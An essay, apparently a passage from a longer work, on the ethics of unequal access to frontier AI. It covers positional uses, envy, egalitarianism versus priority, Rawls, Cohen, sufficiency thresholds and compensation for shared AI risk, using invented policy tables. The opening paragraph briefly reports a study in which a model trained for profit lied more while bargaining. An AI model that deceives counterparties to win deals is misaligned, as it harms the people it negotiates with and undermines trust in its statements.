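Both studies gave the two sides the same model, so neither contradicts the evidence that stronger models get better deals. They show that extra resources improve an agent's odds only if it can exploit them. That limit protects the weaker side, but perhaps only temporarily. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to earn as much as possible, it bargained better and lied more. Training a buyer and a seller together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and reduced the total gains from trade.

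### Which uses of AI are positional

A use of AI is mostly positional when people want something that only some of them can have. In litigation, one side wins at the other's expense, so a better legal model is worth most to a client whose opponent lacks it. Good research on both sides can also lead to a fairer verdict or an earlier settlement, so some of the value is not positional.

In trading, the gains from a better model depend more on rivals not having it. The firm whose model spots a mispriced share first makes the profit a slower firm would have made, and the advantage disappears if every firm buys the faster model. Society gets slightly more accurate prices, but that benefit is probably too small to justify a race over fractions of a second.

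Hiring involves both competition for relative standing and gains that people can share. If 200 people apply for one job and each spends three hours with an AI agent improving the application, they use 600 hours in total and 199 of them still don't get the job. The employer may then add tests to tell the applicants apart, which gives everyone more to prepare for. But an agent that helps a nurse find a vacancy she hadn't heard of can benefit both her and the hospital.

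In cyber conflict, a defender's safety depends on how its tools compare with the attacker's. But when one defender gets access to a better model, other defenders often gain too, because they benefit from one another's repairs, as with Project Glasswing. Giving a hospital a better model for finding flaws hurts only its attackers. Rival states have more reason to worry about each other's access, because each attacks as well as defends and may use a better model for both.

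Medicine is mostly not positional. Screening that saves one patient's sight is worth just as much if it also saves a neighbour's. Consistent with this, earlier studies cited in Celse's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2021) found that people prefer to be healthy even if others are healthier, and most participants in his own survey had egalitarian preferences about health. But good health also helps people compete for jobs, as Brighouse and Swift point out, and an AI agent that gets its user a scarce surgical appointment takes it from another patient.

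Someone who uses an AI tutor to read Homer in Greek loses nothing when others do the same, but a student who uses it to compete for a fixed number of university places is worse off when other applicants use it too. The two cases differ in the user's purpose, so usage data that show only what people ask about would not distinguish them.

α varies between uses of AI, and this matters for policy. Under Policy A, everyone else gets 3 more hours a month. They gain almost the full 60% if they use those hours for medical questions, but may end up worse off if they use them to compete with insiders for contracts. A free public service therefore does the most good for uses with a low α. Where α is high, policy needs to address the gap itself, for example by limiting how much AI each side may use in a small-claims case.

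Companies that supply positional goods also have some responsibility for the competition over them. *Positional Goods and Upstream Agency* observes that philosophers have focused on the people competing for such goods and paid less attention to suppliers. An AI company that sells a faster model to one trading firm gives that firm's rivals a reason to buy it too, and can profit from all of them even if their relative positions end up unchanged.

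### Whether envy should count

Suppose Policy A would leave most people worse off only because they resented the insiders' 400 hours. Economists disagree about whether a government should treat this as a real loss. According to *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, modern economic theory assumes that the uniquely correct choice is the world in which your absolute income is higher, even if your relative income is lower. Under that assumption, the loss would not count. Other economists treat it as an externality, a harm that one person's decisions impose on others, and suggest taxing its causes as governments tax pollution.

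The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude envy, along with malice and sadism, when adding up people's welfare. One reason to exclude envy is that counting it would reward it. If two groups have the same access to AI and one is more resentful of people with better access, a government that counts resentment would do more for the resentful group. It might also have to reject better care for sick people if healthy people disliked seeing them get so much.

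One reason to count envy is that it makes people unhappy, and governments count many kinds of distress without asking whether they are admirable. Celse's results also suggest that much of what looks like envy is a preference for equality. People who would give up being ahead so that everyone could have the same are not malicious, so Harsanyi's reason for excluding envy doesn't obviously apply to them.

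The case for excluding envy is fairly strong, but excluding it removes only part of α. The tenant who loses her home because the landlord had better AI would suffer that loss even if she felt nothing about the landlord. The people in Project Deal who got worse prices also lost out, even though they rated the prices as fair. An assessment of an access policy can leave out envy and still count lost cases, lost jobs and worse prices.

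Insiders in the example now win 95.2% of their contests against everyone else, and under Policy B they would win 92.6%. The formula counts this as a loss like any other, but insiders lose only some of the advantage of facing badly equipped opponents. Unless they had a claim to that advantage, their loss is a weak reason to deny everyone else the extra hours.

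## Whether a wider gap can count against a gain for all

Policy A gives everyone more access than today but puts insiders much further ahead. The objections so far concern people it might harm, such as a translator who loses her clients or a tenant whose landlord has better AI. Suppose instead that it harms nobody, because everyone spends the extra hours on things like reading Homer in Greek, nobody competes, and nobody minds what others have. All three groups are then better off, even after counting the effects of relative standing. Philosophers disagree about whether the wider gap would still count against the policy.

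### Bad in itself, or unjust because of how it arose

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object to how inequality comes about, and think it is unjust when it involves wrongdoing, for example when someone hands out a shared good and denies some people their share. Neither view depends on the effects of inequality, such as envy, which people can regret without valuing equality itself.

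Parfit separates the two views with an imaginary world in which neither half of humanity knows the other exists. In one version, half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. The average is higher in the first version. A telic egalitarian can still call that version worse because it is unequal, but a deontic egalitarian can't, because nobody did anything wrong.

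The telic view naturally covers everyone who ever lives. It implies that it is bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are, and presumably that it is bad that people in 1990 had no chatbots. Deontic views are often narrower, and some apply only within one community or only to people who helped to produce the goods. Someone with such a view could object to the gap between insiders and free users in California but not to the gap between California and Malawi. Parfit points out that this restriction matters enormously, because the greatest inequalities are global.

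Unlike in the divided world, companies and governments decide who gets which frontier AI model, so a deontic egalitarian can ask whether they decided fairly. A rule that only contributors are owed a fair share may also exclude fewer people than it seems to, since developers train their models on text by millions of writers in many countries.

### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better off worse off without benefiting anyone. Policy C does this by cutting insiders from 100 hours to 20. The levelling-down objection uses such cases against the telic view:

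1. If inequality is bad in itself, any change that reduces it makes things better in at least one respect.
2. Policy C reduces inequality, although insiders lose 80 hours each and nobody gains.
3. So if inequality is bad in itself, Policy C makes things better in at least one respect.
4. But a change that is worse for some people and better for nobody does not make things better in any respect.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

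In the standard example, which is harsher, half the population is blind, and blinding the other half would make everyone equal. Hardly any egalitarian would recommend this, but the objection is that they still have to find something good about it, which many people find absurd.

The June shutdown came close to a real case of levelling down. The government told Anthropic to cut off only foreigners, but the company cut off everyone. Americans lost Fable 5 too, and foreigners gained nothing from the Americans' loss. On the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself, this was better in one respect than cutting off foreigners alone.

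Some people may agree, but probably because they dislike sorting customers by nationality, which is an objection to how the gap arose rather than to the gap itself. If a broken cable had cut off only foreign customers, few people would see anything good in a second broken cable that cut off the Americans too.

Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection because they don't claim that inequality makes a situation worse, but this also leaves them with less to say about gaps that nobody wrongly created.

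### Worse, but not worse for anyone

The American philosopher Larry Temkin rejects step 4 in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He traces it to a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be worse (or better) than another in any respect unless it is worse (or better) for someone in some respect. He thinks many other arguments get their force from this principle, including the economists' view that it is irrational to turn down a Pareto improvement.

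His main counterexample compares two afterlives. In the first, saints do well and sinners do badly. In the second, the saints do just as well as before, but the worst mass murderers do better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, yet most people think something about it is bad.

Temkin takes another example from Parfit's work on future people. A generation can have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Different children would be born in each case. Using up the resources is worse for nobody, because the parents gain and the children who would have had better lives never exist. Most people still think it is the worse policy.

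These are good counterexamples to the Slogan as a universal rule, but they are weaker evidence that equality has value. The saints and sinners case depends on desert, and the access example gives no reason to think that insiders deserve more or less than anyone else. Someone can consistently think it is bad for murderers to flourish and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted.

Temkin says he doesn't understand this position, because without the Slogan the levelling-down objection merely denies what egalitarians assert. But a firm judgement about a particular case is evidence about a principle, and Temkin himself relies on such a judgement about the saints. Parfit thinks the objection has great force but isn't decisive, which seems about right.

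### Worse in one way, better overall

Pluralists accept that levelling down is better in one respect and deny that this is a problem, because other things matter more. Temkin, for example, thinks that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is, but he doesn't think it would be better to blind everyone.

A simple formula shows how a pluralist might judge the four options:

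value = average access − λ × inequality

Inequality here is half the average difference in hours between two people picked at random, and λ (lambda) measures how much equality matters. This is one of many possible formulas.

| | Average access | Inequality | Value if λ = 0.5 | Value if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8.8 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Policy A | 18.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| Policy B | 18.7 | 5.6 | 15.9 | 7.6 |
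| Policy C | 8.0 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

If λ is 0.5, Policy A is worse than today in one respect but much better overall. If λ is 2, it is worse overall, even though everyone gains. Parfit calls people who accept the second kind of verdict strong egalitarians. Moderate egalitarians think the benefits always outweigh greater inequality when it is worse for no one.

Parfit argues that equality can still make a difference on the moderate view, even if it seems not to, because when nobody loses, inequality can rise a lot only if someone gains a lot. In the formula, if a small group at the top gains and nobody else's access changes, the average and the inequality rise by almost the same amount. So if λ is 1 or less, a gain that harms nobody always raises the total value.

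A moderate can still reject a change that raises the average but leaves the worst off with less. If paying users rose from 20 hours to 26 and everyone else fell from 5 to 4, the average would rise from 8.8 to 9.1, but with λ at 0.5 the value would fall from 7.2 to 7.0.

On this formula, Policy A ranks below today only if λ is above about 1.7, and Policy C ranks above today once λ is above about 1.01. So anyone who holds the strong view, that the gap alone makes Policy A worse than today, must also prefer Policy C to today, even though it takes 80 hours from each insider and gives them to nobody. This seems a good reason to hold the moderate view.

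### When someone would gain from closing the gap

Another reply to the objection is to reject step 1, the claim that reducing inequality always makes things better in some respect. Temkin mentions that equality might be valuable in itself in some settings and have no value in others, such as a world where everyone is blind. Parfit describes a deontic version, in which we have a reason to remove inequality only when, and because, doing so benefits those who are worse off.

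On this view, Policy C has nothing in its favour. The gap under Policy A counts against it if Policy B is available, because moving from A to B would give each of the worst off another 4 hours. If the insiders' extra hours came from a secure test facility that could not serve anyone else, the gap would not count against Policy A.

That fits most people's judgements, but those judgements may not depend on equality at all, since the 4 extra hours are a reason to prefer Policy B even for someone who ignores the gap. The view is distinct only if it implies that an hour for a person with 8 hours matters more when others have 400 than when others have 12. This is plausible when one body hands out a shared resource, because unequal shares then suggest favouritism, but less plausible when the two groups have no connection.

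Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argued that levelling down positional goods can benefit someone and may also make competition fairer. But they acknowledge that an unfair competition can leave people better off overall. For instance, a small firm might lose contracts to a rival with better AI, while its staff benefit from a medicine that the same AI helped to develop. Their argument applies to many real proposals to limit access at the top, but not to limits on uses that aren't competitive, such as reading Homer.

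### Priority to the worse off

Many people who call themselves egalitarians may not care about equality as such. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. He could move to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish, gaining more than the disabled child would in the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child and called this an egalitarian decision. Parfit suspects that helping the child would be just as urgent if the child had no healthy sibling, in which case the urgency doesn't come from a concern for equality.

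On the alternative, which he calls the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, no matter how much others have. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

In mathematical terms, the value of an outcome is a sum over all the people in it:

W = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

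Here w₁ is the first person's well-being, w₂ the second's, and so on. The function f increases with well-being, because benefits are good, but it is concave, so each extra unit of well-being adds less than the one before. Each term depends only on one person's well-being, not on how it compares with anyone else's.

On the priority view, the wider gap doesn't count against Policy A at all. Everyone's well-being rises, so W rises. Policy C lowers W and has nothing in its favor. But the priority view can still rank Policy A below Policy B, because the hours that go to insiders would do more good elsewhere.

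Temkin agrees that the priority view avoids the levelling-down objection, but denies that its supporters can appeal to the idea behind the Slogan, that only what is good or bad for people matters. If that idea were true, equal benefits would improve the world equally, whoever got them. The priority view says that a benefit improves the world more if it goes to a worse-off person, even though that person gains no more than a better-off person would. So anyone who moves from equality to priority needs a different reason for doing so.

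### Scoring the four options

To score the options, we use the natural logarithm, a common choice, as the function f. It gives an extra hour a weight of roughly one divided by the hours a person already has, so an extra hour counts about 20 times as much for someone with 5 hours as for someone with 100. Doubling anyone's access adds about 0.69 to their score. The next table treats hours of access as well-being. "By person" is the average score across the population, and "by group" adds up one score for each of the three groups.

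| | By person | By group | Hours for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.90 | 9.21 | 5 |
| Policy A | 2.42 | 11.76 | 8 |
| Policy B | 2.74 | 11.18 | 12 |
| Policy C | 1.89 | 7.60 | 5 |

Counted by person, Policy B's total is far higher than A's. In the section on the Pareto test, A's total would have exceeded B's if insiders had got 500 hours instead of 400. Here, each insider would need about 18 quadrillion hours a month for A's total to match B's. The priority view doesn't give absolute priority to the worst off, but with a logarithmic scale and so few insiders, it comes close to doing so.

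Policy A scores higher when each group has equal weight. Insiders are 1% of people and those with the least access are 80%, so each insider counts as much as 80 people in the larger group. That is hard to defend when the groups are just categories in a table, but the same thing happens whenever an assessment averages one score per country, because a small country then counts as much as India. The priority view is about how well off people are, so it should use the score by person.

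Time raises a similar problem. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off now or over their whole lives. A student with 5 hours a month who will soon join a leading AI company has a strong claim by the first standard and a weak one by the second. Her monthly figure is the same as that of a cleaner who will have 5 hours a month for decades.

Another, less controversial reason to use logarithms is that the first few hours may help people more than later ones, because people spend them on the most useful tasks. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit and doesn't care who gets it, could rank Policy B first for that reason. On the priority view, even equal benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Both reasons favour B here, so choosing it doesn't require deciding between the two views.

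### One person's risk and two people's shares

In *Equality versus Priority*, Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that egalitarian views do better than the priority view at respecting both the fact that each person has a single life to lead and the fact that different people have separate lives.

*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) describes Otsuka and Voorhoeve's best-known case, in which a patient has an even chance of a very severe impairment or a slight one. One treatment would help only if the impairment turned out to be severe, the other only if it turned out to be slight. The patient expects the same benefit from each and is indifferent between them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a doctor could reasonably be indifferent too, but the priority view requires the doctor to choose the treatment for the severe impairment.

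They then consider a group in which half the people will develop the severe impairment and half the slight one. Here they agree that the doctor should choose the treatment for the severe impairment. In the first case, one person could weigh their own possible loss against their own possible gain, but in the group the loss and the gain belong to different people. They think the priority view is mistaken because it gives benefits the same weights in both cases.

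The same problem can arise with access to AI. Suppose a woman has an equal chance of getting 4 or 16 hours of access next month. An agency can promise her 3 extra hours if she gets 4, or 4 extra hours if she gets 16. If every hour is worth the same to her, she should prefer the second promise, which adds 2 hours on average, compared with 1.5 for the first. But under a priority view that values hours by their logarithm, the first promise scores 0.28 and the second 0.11. An agency following that view would therefore go against her preference, even though nobody else is involved. If one person were certain to get 4 hours and another 16, helping the first would be much easier to justify.

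Porter replies that protecting the patient from the worse outcome isn't counterintuitive, and that someone who holds the priority view can deny that the weights should change between the two cases. He notes that survey evidence supports the common judgement about groups, but finds no good evidence that people make a different judgement about individuals.

Intuitions about these cases may not be reliable. Most people would probably prefer that the 3 hours go to those at the bottom, but that may be because the hours would be worth more to those people in real life, which the example rules out.

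Some forms of egalitarianism are also open to the objection. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, argue that a view concerned only with how unequal outcomes are can't explain the change either. The debate continues. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses a case that Otsuka himself found, in which the priority view gives the intuitive answer and egalitarianism seems unable to.

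Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection matters most for policies that involve risk, such as a lottery for access, and much less for the choice between Policies A and B, where the gains and losses go to different people.

### The difference principle

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the worst off a stronger claim in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off or, on a looser reading, at least don't harm them. An inequality harms the worst off if they could have been better off without it. The principle applies to a society's basic institutions, after Rawls's other principles have secured equal liberties and fair opportunities.

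The difference principle supports Policy B because B gives the worst-off group 12 hours, more than any other option. It rules out Policy A because 80% of people would have 8 hours when they could have 12. If the only options were today's arrangement and Policy A, the principle would support A, however far ahead the insiders got.

The difference principle and the priority view can also rank policies differently. Suppose a variant of Policy B gave paying users 60 hours instead of 40 but everyone else 11 instead of 12. With logarithms, the variant would be better under the priority view, because the gain to the 19% slightly outweighs the loss to the 80%. It would be worse under the difference principle, because no gain to paying users can make up for a loss to the worst off.

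If insiders could have more hours without any effect on the others, would that be better? Parfit finds three answers in Rawls's book. One passage implies that equality is better, a diagram shows the two outcomes as equally good, and another passage implies that the unequal outcome is better. He thinks the last is Rawls's real view, because Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. They would have no reason to limit gains that they might receive themselves. On this reading, the difference principle is an extreme version of the priority view, and gaps are not bad in themselves.

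### When the larger share is a choice

Rawls also suggested a more direct argument for some inequality, which Fisher and McClennen (2011) set out in two stages in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*. First, nobody deserves their natural talents, so the fair starting point is an equal distribution. Second, if an unequal distribution would make everyone better off, insisting on equality would be irrational. They stress that the argument supports only the most equal distribution among those that are Pareto efficient and better for everyone than the starting point.

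If the starting point is an equal split of today's hours, everyone has 8.8. Policy A fails because it would leave most people with only 8. Policy B gives everyone more than 8.8, so it passes unless a more equal option is also efficient.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked why an equal split that benefits everyone isn't available. Policy B supplies an average of 18.7 hours per person. Split equally, that would give the worst off more than the 12 hours they get under Policy B, and insiders would still have more than their original 8.8. If that split is impossible, it may be because insiders won't do the work for an equal share. *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, describes this refusal as "a justice-denying choice" rather than an objective barrier.

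Cohen (1991) developed the point in his lectures *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, which discuss the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut said that talented people would work harder and that the poor would benefit. Cohen didn't dispute either claim, but he observed that the argument sounds different when a talented rich person makes it to a poor one, because the speaker is one of the people whose choices make it true.

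Cohen compared this to a kidnapper arguing that children should be with their parents, that the kidnapper will return this child only if the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the family can make this argument innocently, and may be right, but the kidnapper can't, because the kidnapper created the need to pay. Cohen recognised major differences between kidnapping and withholding labour, but used the comparison to show that an argument can justify a policy without justifying the behaviour that makes the policy necessary.

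The difference principle can be read in two ways. The lax reading allows an inequality if the worst off need it given how people choose to behave, while the strict reading allows it only if they would need it whatever people chose. Cohen argues that people who sincerely believed in the principle would follow the strict reading in their own lives. For example, a doctor who believed in it and could earn £40,000 would take only about £15,000, if that were enough to do the job and make up for its burdens, and leave the rest for others. Cohen doesn't object to extra pay for especially unpleasant work, because that needn't leave the worker better off overall.

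The political philosopher Brian Barry replies that free choice of occupation is a basic liberty, so nobody may force talented people to work for an equal share. This is a good argument against conscripting AI researchers, but it doesn't address Cohen's question, which was what people committed to justice would freely choose.

Fisher and McClennen add that an equal split of 18.7 hours could itself be improved by giving the talented more hours and the others no fewer. But if every chip is in use, extra hours for one person have to come from another. If the talented could produce more hours, Cohen could again ask why they won't share them.

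Cohen also gives a reason why a gap might count against a gain for all. It isn't necessarily irrational for poor people to refuse an offer that would make them materially better off, if they think the people making it are using their power improperly. Workers do something similar when they stay on strike after they can no longer gain materially from it. So if the only reason there is no better option than Policy A is that insiders refuse to work for less than 400 hours, the 80% could reasonably vote against it.

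### Whether developers need exclusive returns

AI developers can make a similar argument. If competitors could copy a leading model straight away, its developer might never recover the cost of training it, so fewer companies would invest and everyone would have worse AI. On this argument, developers need the profits from being the only seller of a model, and the resulting inequality benefits even people with the least access.

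Cohen considered only rewards for skill and expressly set aside returns on capital, so applying his criticism here means extending it. One important difference is that investors, unlike talented workers, have to pay for chips and electricity before anyone benefits, and they can lose everything they put in.

Part of what investors ask for is necessary even on the strict reading. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and half of such projects fail. Each success then has to earn $1 billion above its running costs to cover its own training and that of a failed project, and a charity would have to find the same money. But if investors would go ahead for $1.2 billion and hold out for $3 billion, the other $1.8 billion is needed only because they choose to demand it. If an hour of agent work costs $2 to supply, that $1.8 billion would pay for 900 million hours, or 9 hours each for 100 million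 people.

No investor can change this alone, and a pension fund that accepts a lower return may be failing its own savers. Cohen was familiar with this kind of excuse, and argued that each rich person's decision is lost among millions of similar ones, so people come to treat the result as part of the course of nature. He thought the right question was how people in general would behave in a just society, but answering it doesn't settle what one fund manager should do now.

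A government has to start from how investors actually behave. If they would stop investing without exclusive returns, it may be right to allow those returns, just as parents may be right to pay a ransom. It can still try to concede less, for example by funding some of the training itself or requiring a free service in exchange.

The evidence on how much exclusivity developers need is mixed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after launching it as a paid service, and a Swiss consortium trained an open model on public supercomputers. So companies and governments fund useful models without keeping them exclusive for long. But neither model was at the frontier, where costs are highest, so these cases don't show that the most expensive models would be built without longer exclusivity.

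Even if developers need exclusive returns, this wouldn't justify everything in Policy A. They earn revenue by selling hours, which is a reason to charge paying users. It would be a reason to give insiders 400 hours each only if the insiders used them to build something that later raised everyone else's access. Some research staff might do that, but a trusted partner that uses its hours to win contracts is less likely to.

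Paid tiers raise the question of whether to take existing differences in income as given. Cohen discusses public hospitals that sell better care to rich patients and spend some of the revenue on everyone. This benefits poor patients, but only because other people were already rich enough to pay. Similarly, $200-a-month subscriptions may help fund a free chatbot. That is a good reason not to abolish the subscriptions now, but it doesn't show that the incomes that pay for them are fair.

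The argument from investment also justifies exclusive sales only for a limited time. If a developer needs one year of them to cover its costs and risks, the argument doesn't justify a second. Governments will find it hard to set the limit, because the developer knows its costs much better than they do and gains from overstating them.

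## A guaranteed minimum and compensation for shared risk

Someone who sees nothing bad in inequality itself can still think that everybody should get some share of AI. One reason is that everyone should have enough, though this gives no claim to a billionaire, who already has enough. Another is that developers expose everyone to the risks of advanced AI and so owe everyone part of the benefits, in which case a billionaire has the same claim as anyone else.

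### Having enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 for the sufficiency view, which holds that what matters morally is whether people have enough. If everyone did, he thought, it would be "of no moral consequence" whether some had more than others. A review of his later book *On Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that he meant enough for a life a person could reasonably find satisfying, not just enough to survive. According to *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), the amount can vary with a person's aims and circumstances, but it doesn't depend on what others have.

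The philosopher Paula Casal separated the view into a positive thesis, that it is important for people to live above some threshold, and a negative thesis, that certain other principles of distribution, such as equality, don't matter. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), she concluded that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them. Her main objection, quoted in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, is that Frankfurt never shows that the distribution of further resources stops mattering once everyone has enough.

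The table shows how, in an invented example, the share of people without enough AI depends on how many hours a month count as enough.

| Enough means | Today | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 hours | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 15 hours | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If 6 hours are enough, the negative thesis gives no reason to prefer Policy B, even though it would give most people 12 hours instead of 8. If the line is at 15 hours, counting the people below it shows no difference between today and either policy, although both help. By that count, it could even be an improvement to take an hour from someone with 5 hours and give it to someone with 14, because that brings one more person up to the line. It is better to measure how far below the line people are. On average, those without enough are 10 hours short today, 7 under Policy A and 3 under Policy B.

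Some supporters of sufficiency have given up the negative thesis. Timmer (2021) describes an alternative, the shift thesis, that our reasons for benefiting people change but don't disappear once they have enough. Someone who accepts it can still prefer Policy B when 6 hours are enough, though less strongly than if people were below the line. *Why not More Equality?* adds that a person can be agnostic about inequality above the line, rather than indifferent to it, and still have practical reasons to deal with insufficiency first.

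Casal seems right that a guaranteed minimum is not enough by itself. A low minimum ignores large gaps above it, while one so high that nearly everyone falls below it gives little guidance on whom to help first. A minimum still has much to recommend it as a first priority for policy, partly because people who disagree about equality can agree on it.

### What counts as enough when the frontier moves

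A government could guarantee a fixed level of access, such as ten hours a month of an agent as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. This gets cheaper over time. If the price of a given capability halves every year, a guarantee that costs $20 a month today will cost $2.50 in three years. But by then schools and employers may expect people to use much better models, and the guaranteed one may be of little use.

Tying the guarantee to the frontier avoids this problem but raises others. A government might promise everyone a model no more than six months behind the best. A six-month lag matters more when the frontier moves faster, so the promise doesn't keep the gap constant. The government could also keep its promise by slowing progress on the best models, which would give nobody more access. And people could fall below the minimum just because the best models improved, which fits badly with Frankfurt's idea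 that whether someone has enough doesn't depend on what others have.

The minimum could instead be the AI a person needs to take part in society, for example to look for work, follow a course or deal with a public office. Adam Smith made a similar point about clothing in 1776, when he wrote that a day labourer in his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The minimum rises when institutions start to assume that everybody has an AI agent. If a tax office closes its counters and accepts only returns filed by software, everyone needs software that can file one.

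Participation is the best of these standards because it ties the guarantee to what people need. It is harder to measure than hours or months of lag, but a government could test it by giving the guaranteed service to a sample of people and checking whether they can complete a benefit claim in their own language. It also gives institutions a way to help, since people need less from the guaranteed service if the tax office keeps its counters open.

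### Countries without frontier models

The same question arises for whole countries. The UN panel's November 2026 brief, published shortly before an AI safety summit in Barbados, recommends narrow systems and adapted open models as alternatives to frontier AI. According to Xinhua, the panel said a country should choose based on the problem it wants to solve, and noted that economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models are still uncertain.

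Whichever route a country takes, results depend on data, skills and institutions as well as compute. The panel found that data is the most valuable of these to reuse but receives the least investment. Its value for reuse makes sense, because a good collection of farmers' questions in a local language can help train one model after another, while chips go out of date. UNIN adds that test questions written with native speakers let a country check how well a system works for its own people. Without such tests, a government might guarantee a service that works well only in English.

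The panel's position is weakest where people compete. Under the simple contest formula used earlier, a tenant with 12 hours of AI has at least a one-in-four chance against her landlord only if he has 36 hours or fewer. If he has 360, she needs 120 for the same chance. No fixed number of hours is enough for a lawsuit, so either the minimum has to rise with the other side's access or a court has to limit how much AI both sides use.

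The panel also said that countries taking these routes can sidestep many AI risks. They can avoid some, such as dependence on a foreign provider, but not the risks from other people's models. An attacker can use a frontier model against a hospital in Barbados even if no one in Barbados uses one.

### The girl in Azerbaijan

Risks like this are the basis of a different argument for sharing. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, discuss AI that greatly exceeds human intellectual abilities and could do almost all human work. They treat its arrival this century as an assumption and ask what would follow for policy. Their argument for universal benefits has roughly these steps:

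1. The creation of superintelligent AI would carry some risk of catastrophe, including human extinction.
2. Everyone alive would bear that risk, whether or not they took part in the project or agreed to it.
3. Fairness requires that people who bear such a risk get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.
4. So everyone alive at the time should get a share.

One example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk like everybody else, so she should also share the benefit. The argument doesn't depend on her being poor, or on anyone else having more.

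Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people exposed to risk by others, especially when compensating them after the harm would be impossible. A court can order a driver to pay an injured pedestrian, but after a catastrophe the victims may be dead and the developer may have no money.

The first step of the argument has current support. When the UN panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). His statement doesn't establish how large the risk is, but the argument requires only that the risk be too large to ignore.

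The third step is more controversial because people routinely impose small risks on one another without paying compensation. Drivers, for example, don't pay every pedestrian they pass. A reasonable reply is that most of these risks are mutual, since pedestrians also drive or at least get deliveries from people who do, whereas the girl in Azerbaijan imposes no comparable risk on AI developers.

If the third step is right, the compensation could be enormous. Suppose the risk of death is 1% and an average person would accept it for $10,000. Paying 7.6 billion people would cost $76 trillion, almost as much as the whole world produced in 2017. No developer could pay that in advance. Only a successful transition could produce the money, so it is natural to pay the compensation out of the transition's benefits.

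But letting each person name a price would be a mistake. Rich people usually demand more money than poor people to accept the same risk, so a software engineer in California would get more than the girl. Equal payments fit the argument better, because both risk their lives.

Paying people for a risk also doesn't mean they agreed to it, and some would refuse a 1% risk of death at any price. The argument therefore supports a duty for developers to share if they go ahead, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

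### Three aims for sharing out the gains

Bostrom and colleagues draw three aims from their discussion of who should get what. The first is universal benefit, which follows from the argument above.

Their second aim is epsilon-magnanimity, named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small positive quantity. The idea is that in a very rich world, a tiny amount of generosity would be enough to meet many needs. If a country became so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving 0.1% instead of nothing would make a huge difference, while giving 10% instead of 1% might matter much less. So it would be more important to make sure that generosity never falls to zero than to raise its average level.

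They illustrate this with a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone, which would cost $304 trillion a year for 7.6 billion people. For that to take only 5% of world output, output would have to be about $6,000 trillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to grow 50- to 75-fold, which is about six doublings.

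The arithmetic is sound, but the timing is very uncertain. World output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson argues that after the arrival of human-level AI the economy could double every year or even every month, so six doublings would take six years or six months. A government that promises each citizen $40,000 is relying on growth much closer to Hanson's forecast than to the historical record.

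Smaller sums could still matter much sooner. In 2017, 5% of world output was about $530 per person. The World Bank classes countries as low-income if their average income is $1,145 or less, so paying each person $530 would raise average incomes in those countries by about 46% or more.

It is also unclear how much $40,000 would buy. AI might make medicine and entertainment very cheap, but it can't produce more land in the centre of Baku. If other people's incomes rose much faster than the guaranteed one, recipients could still be priced out of things in fixed supply.

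The third aim, continuity, is to keep institutions stable enough for people to make and keep agreements, and to avoid unnecessary upheaval in who has wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, from permutation, in which different people become the richest or most influential. Permutation can help the poor on average, since they have less to lose from a random swap. But people who want redistribution for moral reasons usually want less inequality, and wouldn't be satisfied if a few poor people changed places with a few rich ones.

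Of the three aims, continuity has the weakest basis in fairness, because it protects people's existing positions whether or not those positions are fair. The best case for it is practical, since a promise to share future gains is worth little if the courts and governments that should enforce it don't survive the transition.

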